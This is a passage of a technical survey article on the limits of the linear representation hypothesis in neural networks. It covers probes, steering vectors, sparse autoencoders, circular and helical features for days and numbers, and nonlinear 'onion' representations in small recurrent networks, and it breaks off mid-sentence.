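# Limits of the linear representation hypothesis: multidimensional and nonlinear features in neural networks

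## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a neural network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that the text is in French or that it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a series of vectors called activations, one per layer. All the possible activations at one layer make up an activation space, which has thousands of dimensions in a large model. If the hypothesis is right, the network records a feature by shifting the activation along that feature's direction.

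In 2013, years before the idea became popular, researchers found that the vectors a language model had learned for single words followed a kind of arithmetic. "Queen" minus "king" was close to "woman" minus "man", as if one direction in the space meant "female". The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after Anthropic researchers used it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers containing the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

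Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a tool. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a feature from activations. They add a steering vector to activations to change what the model does, for instance to switch its output from English to French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and consists of a direction and a number for how active it is. The dictionary can have more entries than the space has dimensions because of a second hypothesis, superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives them nearly perpendicular directions and only a few are active at a time.

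*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, "assumes the linear representation hypothesis in nonlinear models". A neural network is a nonlinear function, and its design doesn't require it to represent information as directions, but an SAE can only return directions. If a network stores a feature in another way, the SAE will still produce a list of latents, and nothing in the list will show that this has happened.

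### Addition, scaling, dimension and readout

The 2022 definition described an activation as a weighted sum,

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each W is the direction of a feature and each x is the strength with which that feature is present. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn returned to this formula in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and conceded that it had run two different claims together.

The linear representation hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that features are linear in the mathematical sense. This requires composition as addition, meaning that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors, and intensity as scaling, meaning that a stronger instance of a feature has a longer vector pointing the same way. The second claim is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single line. The first claim doesn't imply the second. A feature could fill a plane, with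 the angle representing its value and the distance from the origin representing its intensity, and still add to other features in the ordinary way.

Olah and Jermyn care much more about addition and scaling than about the number of dimensions. If some features need several dimensions, most existing work can adapt with little change. If addition and scaling fail, basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights become open again. This ranking is fair, and much of the field has since adopted it. Sharkey and colleagues base their statement of the hypothesis on addition and scaling, and treat the older requirement that features be one-dimensional as refuted.

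Another candidate property is linear readout, which means that a linear function of the activation recovers a feature's intensity with little noise. Olah and Jermyn left open whether this belongs in the definition. It follows from the other properties when features are one-dimensional and their directions are well separated, but under superposition it can fail even when the other properties hold. Take three features in a two-dimensional space, with directions 120 degrees apart. If one is active at strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1 and readouts along the other two give −0.5, which the network can clip to zero. If two are active at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5, even though addition and scaling still hold exactly. In thousands of dimensions the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, which reduces the interference but does not eliminate it. How much interference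 a readout can tolerate matters a good deal for SAEs and probes.

### Strong and weak versions

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, from a strong version, in which "all (or the vast majority of)" them do. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, regarded the weak version as well supported and the strong one as speculative. Finding many linear features is poor evidence that no other kind exists, particularly when the search tools can find only linear ones.

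The strong version matters because some safety plans depend on it. One proposal is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. That works only if the list is complete, and Smith saw no reason to expect that it would be. A chess program might represent the board explicitly but have no feature for the rule that knights move in an L; the rule could exist only in how its circuits behave. Smith later thought the essay had been too cautious and that its title should have called the hypothesis wrong outright.

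Lee and colleagues list published counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers. No single counterexample can refute the weak version, because it claims only that some features are represented linearly, and a defender can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of them.

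### A formal version

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, aimed to state the hypothesis precisely enough to prove results about it. They started from three senses in which people already used it. In the subspace sense, the vector differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and similar pairs lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

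Their model of a language model has two sets of vectors. The network maps a context x, such as "Long live the", to a vector λ(x). Each word y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y) of its own, its unembedding. The probability of the next word is then a softmax:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

A concept here is a two-valued factor that can change while everything else stays fixed. It is defined by counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", which differ in gender and, ideally, in nothing else. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable.

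A concept W has a direction in the space of unembeddings, written γ̄_W, if the difference within every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of γ̄_W. From here the link to probing takes one line of algebra. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the softmax's normalising sum, which leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)ᵀγ̄_W

for some positive number α. So the log-odds of the concept are a linear function of the context vector, which is exactly the form of a linear probe, with γ̄_W as its weights. It is in one respect a cleaner probe than a trained one. If the French text in a dataset were mostly about men, a trained probe for French could pick up maleness as well, whereas a direction built from word pairs would not.

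Steering requires a direction among the context vectors, λ̄_W. Park and colleagues define it using pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that shift the odds of one concept but not of any causally separable concept. They prove that adding λ̄_W to a context vector raises the probability of the target concept without changing the odds of the causally separable ones.

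Each concept therefore has two directions, one for reading and one for writing, and there is no automatic way to turn one into the other. Multiplying one coordinate of every context vector by ten and dividing the same coordinate of every unembedding by ten leaves all the products λ(x)ᵀγ(y) unchanged, and so the model's outputs too. But the steering vector grows in that coordinate, the probe shrinks, and the angles between concepts change. Training constrains only the outputs, so it gives no reason to trust the ordinary angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves more generally that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, even though software stores both as lists of numbers, and that only an additional choice of inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) connects them.

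Park and colleagues choose the inner product by its meaning. They require causally separable concepts to be perpendicular, and call any inner product with this property causal. To find one they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is statistically independent of its value on a separable one: learning that the word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

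⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩_C = γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings across the vocabulary. In effect the formula rescales the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction, an operation known as whitening. It is one member of a family of solutions, and they picked it for simplicity, having no principle that singles it out. What it buys is a conversion rule:

λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_W

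Average the differences over a list of word pairs, multiply by one matrix, and the probe becomes a steering vector.

### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2. They used 27 concepts: 22 from a standard set of word analogies (such as verb forms, plurals, and countries and capitals), four pairs of languages, and the contrast between common and uncommon words. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the held-out pair lined up with it, compared with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 concepts, the real pairs lined up much better than the random ones. They found no common direction for the relation between a thing and its part, perhaps because a thing has many parts and none is its natural counterpart.

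The directions also worked as probes. The French–Spanish direction, built from single words, separated passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. The directions could also be used for steering. In contexts such as "Long live the", where the model's top choice was "king", adding increasing amounts of the gender vector moved "queen" to first place and pushed "king" out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed, as the theory predicts for a separable concept like capitalisation.

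The steering result is less independent of the other results than it looks. Only the softmax comes after λ(x), so adding αλ̄_W changes the log-odds between two words by α times λ̄_Wᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) in every context. The factor multiplying α is the causal inner product between the concept's direction and the difference between the two words' vectors. An unchanged capitalisation score is therefore a second measurement of the fact that the gender and capitalisation directions are nearly perpendicular.

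Near-perpendicular directions are also easy to obtain. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, pointed out that two random vectors in d dimensions have an expected cosine of zero, with a typical deviation of about 1/√d, and that whitening pushes the vocabulary further towards perpendicularity. They tested a follow-up, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which uses the same whitening step to study hierarchies such as mammal and animal. They found that joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions, were roughly perpendicular. Made-up categories that mixed words like "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" were roughly perpendicular too, and even random, untrained unembeddings gave the same results.

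A revised version of the hierarchy paper responded with new baselines. When the estimates for a category and its parent came from separate sets of words, the real vocabulary kept its perpendicular structure and a shuffled vocabulary lost it, so some of the evidence for hierarchies still stands. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, the near-zero products between unrelated concepts are now weak evidence. But chance does not explain the alignment of held-out pairs, which was compared with a random baseline from the start, or the clearly non-zero products between related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts.

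### Which concepts, and which layer

The formalization covers only concepts that have two values and show up as a contrast between single tokens. Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way, and that even "king" and "queen" are an ambiguous pair, since the words also name neighbouring playing cards. The 2025 follow-up relaxes the contrast requirement to include features such as whether a word names an animal.

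The restriction to the final layer is harder to remove. The softmax formula describes only the last vector before the output, and Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. Neither do Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), who argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that training to predict the next token itself encourages linear structure. Yet Lee and colleagues find that experiments tend to report the clearest linear features in the middle of a network. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for traits such as sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Several of the nonlinear representations they list come from the last layer. Nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch, and until somebody does, a theorem about the final layer is weak support for an SAE trained on a middle one.

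### A version that could be false

Lee and colleagues conclude that the question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is too underspecified to answer. They propose that a testable claim should specify the model, layer, feature and data, because changing any of these can change the answer. For example, results can vary with the data used. A set of word vectors called GloVe reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. Results can also vary with how the feature is defined, as researchers found in 2023 when they probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly. In 2025 work on the models GPT-J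 and OLMo 7B, relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not.

It must also be clear whether a claim concerns how a representation forms or how the network uses it. Formation covers the path from input to activation. In this sense, a feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the activation predicts it on the stated data with an error below a stated tolerance, which can be tested with probes. Use covers the path from activation to output, and testing it requires an intervention, a change made to the activation during a run. If the network relies on the representation, altering it should alter the output in the corresponding way. Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the representation, because an activation can contain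 information that no later layer uses.

This makes individual claims checkable but does not settle what should count as linear. The linear function in the definition of formation may return one number or several. A model that placed the seven days of the week around a circle could therefore meet the definition, with the function returning each day's two coordinates. It could also satisfy Olah and Jermyn's addition and scaling conditions. Lee and colleagues nonetheless classify the circular days as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, which requires a single direction per feature.

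## Do language models use features that need more than one dimension?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and tested whether the models use that circle. They first had to define a multidimensional feature. Finding a plane that holds information is not enough, because any two one-dimensional features can be combined to give such a plane.

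### When a feature is irreducible

They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input on which the feature is active. The latitude and longitude of a place form a vector of two numbers, but they vary independently, so it makes more sense to count them as two features. If each dog breed has its own direction and a word names only one breed at a time, the breeds span many dimensions, but the model uses only one of them at once.

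A feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two parts,

Rf + c = (a, b)

that meet at least one of two conditions. The feature is separable if the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is a mixture if b is zero on some fraction of the inputs, where only a varies, and those inputs don't overlap with the rest. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift make it separable or a mixture.

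To see why a circle passes this test, number the days from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6, and place day α at

(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate confuses Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. The second happens to give seven different values, but in the order Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday, which is no help in counting days. In the plane, by contrast, adding two days is always a rotation by 4π/7, or about 103 degrees. The new first coordinate is

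x′ = −0.22x − 0.97y

which depends on both of the old ones. Tuesday and Sunday start with the same x, but two days later Tuesday has become Thursday, at −0.90, and Sunday has become Tuesday, at 0.62.

Real activations are noisy and never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned the conditions into scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A value near zero means that some rotation makes the parts independent. For seven equally likely points on the circle the minimum is 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits it takes to identify a day. The mixture index is

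M_ε(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε√E[(v · f + c)²])

In a plane, the ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line. A high value suggests a mixture. When ε, which sets the band's width, is 0.1, a band can hold at most two of the seven days of the week. This softer measure is needed because the strict definition would count the days as a mixture even if each were a single exact point, since a line can pass through Monday and miss the other six.

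The definition also changes the superposition hypothesis. An activation x becomes a sum

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each f is an irreducible feature of low dimension and each matrix V places it in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the size of the activation space. But the number they can guarantee falls steeply as features gain dimensions. If that bound is close to the truth, a network has good reason to give each feature as few dimensions as possible.

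### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

An SAE can only return directions, but a group of its latents can reveal a plane. If an SAE had only two latents for the weekday plane, it would have to activate both on almost every weekday, and its training penalises every active latent. It achieves a lower training loss with many latents that point in different directions around the plane. Neighbouring latents then point in nearly the same direction (they have high cosine similarity), so a clustering algorithm can group them.

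Engels and colleagues therefore clustered an SAE's latents by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from each cluster alone. They projected each reconstruction onto planes formed by pairs of its leading principal components (the directions in which the points vary most) and computed both indices for each plane. On artificial data with two circles embedded in ten dimensions, the clustering recovered both circles.

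"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, into 1,000 clusters and ranked them by the separability index times one minus the mixture index. The cluster for days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. A second way of combining the indices moved months down to 105th, so the ranking narrows the search but a person still has to look at the plots. An inspection of roughly 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, found days and months again, but no other clear case.

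The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone on which the angle gives the day, which fits the scaling condition. Positions between the named points are also meaningful. In Mistral, "winter" fell between December and January, and "very late on Monday" fell on Tuesday's side of Monday, as expected if the feature is a continuous circle rather than seven unrelated features.

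Engels and colleagues were puzzled to find so few multidimensional features. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, or the clustering may have been too weak. Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, in which case tests on planes would miss them. Multidimensional features may also be rare. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it shows that irreducible features exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

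### Changing the day inside the model

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day or month and every offset up to a full cycle. The models included Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
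| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both circular representations but did about as well as guessing, so a model can evidently have such a representation without being able to calculate with it.

For the other two models, they trained a circular probe, a linear map from the first five principal components of the activation to the two coordinates of the circle. Then, at the day's token, they moved the activation's circle coordinates to the exact point for a different day and set everything else in the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the other day.

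The circular intervention also usually beat replacing only the five principal components, but that comparison is less fair. Replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and it may still have contained traces of the original day, which the circular intervention erased.

In one layer of Mistral, they also moved the point off the circle, trying 100 angles at distances from zero to twice the normal radius. The day the model favoured depended on the angle, as it should if the angle encodes the day.

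A probe trained on the task's own activations might have found a plane that just happened to work, so they repeated the intervention with the plane from the SAE cluster, which they had found without using the task. They measured success by the original answer's logit (its score before the softmax) minus the new answer's logit, so lower is better. At layer 8 of Mistral, where both planes came from, the SAE plane scored −2.01 and the probe's plane −2.58. At layer 6, the same SAE plane scored −2.32, while the probe's plane no longer had an effect (0.03). The SAE plane is therefore better evidence that the circle is part of the model's representation and not a product of fitting the probe.

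### How models add

These interventions show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they reach the answer by rotating it. Engels and colleagues thought the models might do this, because a circle for the answer also appears in Mistral's later layers.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model uses a different method. When asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It combines the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears reliably only at layers 22–25. When they copied the relevant part of the layer-18 activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from month questions into sums, produced the expected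 number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. On month questions with offsets of up to two years, the model was always correct when the answer fell in the same calendar year but only 55% of the time when the count ran past December, whereas a rotation would treat the two cases alike.

The addition itself, however, runs on other circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a generalised helix,

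helix(a) = C[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and sine pair for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a matrix C that places the result in activation space. Each number has a position on a line and an angle on several dials. The dial with period 10 gives the last digit, so 7 and 17 share an angle there but differ on the dial with period 100. The one with period 2 only separates odd from even, which takes a single dimension.

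To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix point for the right number, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. At the best layer, the logit rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the real activation for the right number, 6.13 with nine principal components, and 3.09 with a polynomial that had as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal relevance, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. But the principal components worked better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, which suggests that number representations have further structure.

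Adding on a dial means adding angles, and the coordinates of the sum come from a standard identity:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

This requires multiplication, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model performs it. Feucht and colleagues later came closer by identifying 28 neurons at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation, and on the calendar questions about 17 of the 28 take one reading from the starting point and the other from the offset. Feucht and colleagues could also steer calendar answers with circles fitted only to ordinary sums, but they had to increase the circles' radius tenfold, so later layers probably rely on something else as well.

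Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a closed curve through the average activation for each weekday answer at layer 28 of the same model, near the output. When they moved the activation along the curve from one day to another, probability passed through the days in between, in order. When they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. On the idealised circle, which has radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday is 0.22 from the centre, where no ordinary weekday lies.

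### Why circles and curves form

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from how often words occur together. They assume that how strongly two months are associated in text depends only on the time between them. In a table of these associations for all twelve months, each row is then the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Simple word-embedding models learn the table's main eigenvectors, which are cosine and sine waves because of this symmetry. The slowest pair completes one cycle a year and gives each month the coordinates of a point on a circle. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples in further dimensions. Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve.

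The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to recover the months' order. The proofs cover only word embeddings, which ignore context, but the predicted shapes also match the internal activations of large models. Word embeddings form circles without calculating anything, so a circle in a language model may play no part in the model's calculations.

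*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains the curvature by what it lets later layers compute with a linear function. If a quantity z lies along a simple arc, a linear function can recover z but little else. If the curve also bends through dimensions that encode z² and z³, a linear function can return any cubic polynomial of z. The paper also reports that the weekday circle in Mistral weaves through a third dimension. This account of why a curve is useful is compatible with the explanation of how training data produce one.

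Modell and colleagues found that distances along such a curve can differ from the actual distances between the things represented. GPT-2's representations of twentieth-century years fit a logarithmic scale counted back from 2019, the year the model was released, so consecutive years are further apart late in the century than early in it.

### Does a circle refute the hypothesis?

This evidence refutes the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Whether it also refutes linearity depends on what has to be linear. Engels and colleagues first called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, then added "One-Dimensionally" after other researchers objected. They now accept that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. However, Lee and colleagues list both the circles and the number helix as nonlinear counterexamples, and Kantamneni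 and Tegmark describe the helix as a nonlinear manifold.

Both descriptions are accurate. No straight line follows the points, but a circular probe is a linear map, and reading off the day is linear as well. Give each day k the score

x cos(2πk/7) + y sin(2πk/7)

and the correct day scores 1, its two neighbours 0.62 and the rest less.

These seven scores are hard to interpret as seven one-dimensional features. Neighbouring directions would have a cosine of 0.62, whereas superposition requires directions to be nearly perpendicular. Seven separate features also wouldn't explain why "very late on Monday" falls between two of the directions.

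Some operations on the circle are not linear. No linear function of the two coordinates returns the day's number from 0 to 6. Adding a fixed offset, such as two days, is a linear map, but adding an offset that the model has read from the prompt requires multiplying coordinates. This computation is nonlinear, though the representation still satisfies the addition and scaling conditions that Olah and Jermyn set out at Anthropic.

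The hypothesis therefore seems to survive in a broader form, with subspaces in place of directions. But the claim that every feature lies in a linear subspace is true of any network, because the whole activation space is a linear subspace of itself. The claim is informative only if the subspaces must be small and nearly perpendicular to each other, as the revised superposition hypothesis requires. Engels and colleagues describe their evidence for that hypothesis as preliminary.

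## Are there representations that no linear subspace captures?

Representing the weekdays as a circle takes two dimensions, but a linear function of the activation can still pick out the day. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks in which linear readout fails almost completely. They called these onion representations, because the network stores tokens in layers and has to remove the outer layer to reach the next one.

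### Several values on one line

The decimal 0.372 works in a similar way. It is a single number that holds three digits, each at its own scale. The largest multiple of 0.1 that fits in it is 0.3, so the first digit is 3. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.072. The largest multiple of 0.01 that fits in that is 0.07, so the second digit is 7, and the remaining 0.002 gives the third digit, 2.

Packing the digits 3, 7 and 2 into 0.372 is linear, since 0.372 is 0.1 × 3 + 0.01 × 7 + 0.001 × 2, but unpacking them is nonlinear. A function ax + b that returned the second digit would have to give 7 for both 0.372 and 0.472, which is only possible if a is zero. It would then also give 7 for 0.382, whose second digit is 8.

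Csordás and colleagues found this kind of packing in networks they trained to repeat sequences. Each sequence had one to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols, followed by a marker for the start of the repeat phase. In that phase, the network had to output the tokens in their original order, and it received each token it output as its next input.

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design from 2014. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries everything it remembers in one activation, its hidden state. When the marker arrives, that one vector has to hold the whole sequence. At each step, a GRU computes a candidate vector u from the new token and the old state, and mixes it in:

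h_new = (1 − z)h_old + zu

The gate z has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. A value near 1 overwrites the coordinate, and a value near 0 preserves it. If all these values move a little closer to 0 at every step, each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

A stripped-down model that Csordás and colleagues built shows that this is enough to solve the task. Its state is

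h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …

where x₁ is the vector for the first token. The later tokens have a combined weight below 0.67, so the first token dominates and the output layer can identify it. The model outputs that token, receives it as its next input and subtracts its vector, which leaves the second token as the largest. All five training runs of this model reached perfect accuracy.

### Three hypotheses about the GRUs

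The onion representation was the third explanation that Csordás and colleagues tried. Their GRUs had hidden states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions. The smallest GRU repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, the next smallest 97%, and the rest essentially all.

They first supposed that the network gives each position in the sequence its own linear subspace. If so, copying the values in the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the state for "b4a1" into the state for "XdYc" should make the network output "bdac". To look for these subspaces, they froze the GRU's weights and trained a rotation of the state space, along with an assignment of each rotated dimension to one position or none. The copying worked well only in the two largest networks.

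Their next guess was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. It could then repeat a sequence by looking up the token it had just output and producing that token's partner. This was worth checking because a representation can look nonlinear when researchers search for the wrong feature, as the Othello model's representation of the board did. Subspaces for pairs explained the behaviour of the network of size 256 and about half the behaviour at size 128, but none of it at 48 or 64.

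Csordás and colleagues then looked at the gates. In the largest network, individual gates shut sharply at different positions, so each token kept some coordinates to itself. At size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together. This suggested the onion, and they tested it by learning a vector e for each token and a scale s for each position j. To replace the token at position j, they changed the state to

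h′ = h + s_j(e_new − e_old)

The table gives the share of cases in which each kind of intervention produced the intended sequence.

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per token pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

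Without the learned decay in the scales, the onion intervention's accuracy at size 64 dropped from 87% to 21%.

A high onion score doesn't prove that a network uses an onion, since the intervention also works on the largest networks, where the position subspaces work perfectly. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the gates of large networks also close in order. The intervention can roughly approximate this pattern because it lets each coordinate decay at its own rate. The case for the onion in small networks therefore depends on the linear searches having failed because there was no linear subspace to find, not because they missed one.

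To check that the search method could find subspaces in such small networks, they trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs during the repeat phase and so couldn't peel off one token at a time. At size 64, the same search found subspaces for token pairs with 95% accuracy, so it can succeed in a space of that size. At size 48 it reached only 18%, but that network was also bad at the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether the search can work at the smallest size.

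On the original size-48 network, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, a small nonlinear network recovered 2%, and a probe that removed tokens one at a time recovered 92%. The figures at size 64 were 1%, 4% and 97%. A GRU trained as a probe on the size-64 states recovered 98% when it received its own outputs as input and 25% when it didn't. A linear probe recovered 89% when the original network had been trained without that feedback.

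### What an onion breaks

In the idealised onion, the activation is still a sum of scaled vectors, much as in Olah and Jermyn's definition of linearity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes onions this way, with the direction giving the symbol and the order of magnitude giving its position. Replacing a token also works by adding a vector, as in steering.

But scale no longer measures intensity. In the stripped-down model, a token in first position at 40% strength would have the same representation as that token in second position at full strength. If the token c appears in both second and third position, the state contains 0.56c, and because both copies lie on the same line, no subspace contains one without the other.

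Counting "c in second place" and "c in third place" as two features, each with its own vector, doesn't make the onion fit the linear description. The sum would be correct, but the two vectors would point the same way, whereas superposition needs them to be nearly perpendicular. Because positions share directions, the onion needs only 30, one for each symbol. Giving each of the 30 symbols a separate direction in each of nine positions would take 270, which is a lot to keep apart in 64 dimensions.

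In the trained GRUs, however, different coordinates can shrink at different rates, so the vectors for the same token in two positions may not be exactly parallel. The linear probes still fail, which shows that the remaining difference is too small or too entangled for them to decode.

### Does this happen in larger models?

One objection is that these networks are tiny and that larger ones switched to linear subspaces on the same task. Csordás and colleagues reply that large language models also have far more features than dimensions, so they may be under similar pressure to save space. That is a fair point, but superposition already saves space, and an onion has the serious drawback that its contents can be read only in order, starting from the outside. Csordás and colleagues concede that it can't serve as a general memory from which a network retrieves any item at any time.

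A transformer, the design behind most language models, also needs this kind of packing less because its attention layers can read earlier tokens directly. Onions seem more likely in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks. Csordás and colleagues suspected that onions could arise in both but tested neither. The 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues still lists onions only for a GRU. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* stated in August 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that computes with a nonlinear representation of a variable.

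The closest later result for transformers is in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), which reports evidence that the length of the whole activation encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, at least in models that use LayerNorm, a standard form of normalisation. If this holds up, scale encodes something other than intensity in these models too. However, an activation's length can hold only one value, whereas an onion representation holds several at different scales.

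Small recurrent networks don't always form onion representations. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), simple recurrent networks with 32 dimensions learned a process made of five independent parts, and linear regression recovered all five. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, so the networks had spare dimensions. Together with the results from GRUs trained without feedback, this suggests that onions form only when dimensions are scarce and the task lets the network unpack its memory in order.

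### One steering direction, four behaviours

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt of Columbia University sought counterexamples closer to everyday work on language models. Hewitt used gradient descent to find steering vectors with unusual properties for common language models and steering goals. The training favoured vectors that made the desired responses more likely and penalised those that disturbed the model's output distribution.

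In one experiment, Hewitt found a single direction v and four strengths such that adding v at each strength steered the model towards a different task, and only that task. One task was negative sentiment, where the model was asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop and had to write something that another language model judged negative. If strength measured intensity, adding more of v would produce more of the same behaviour instead of switching the model to a different task.

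In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well for a different task. Their sum steered it for a third, unrelated task. If the vectors stood for features and features combined by addition, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

These results show that the network responds to added vectors in a highly nonlinear way. They don't show that it stores features nonlinearly. Imagine a model that computes a linear score for each of four behaviours and then displays whichever scores highest. Let adding αv make the scores

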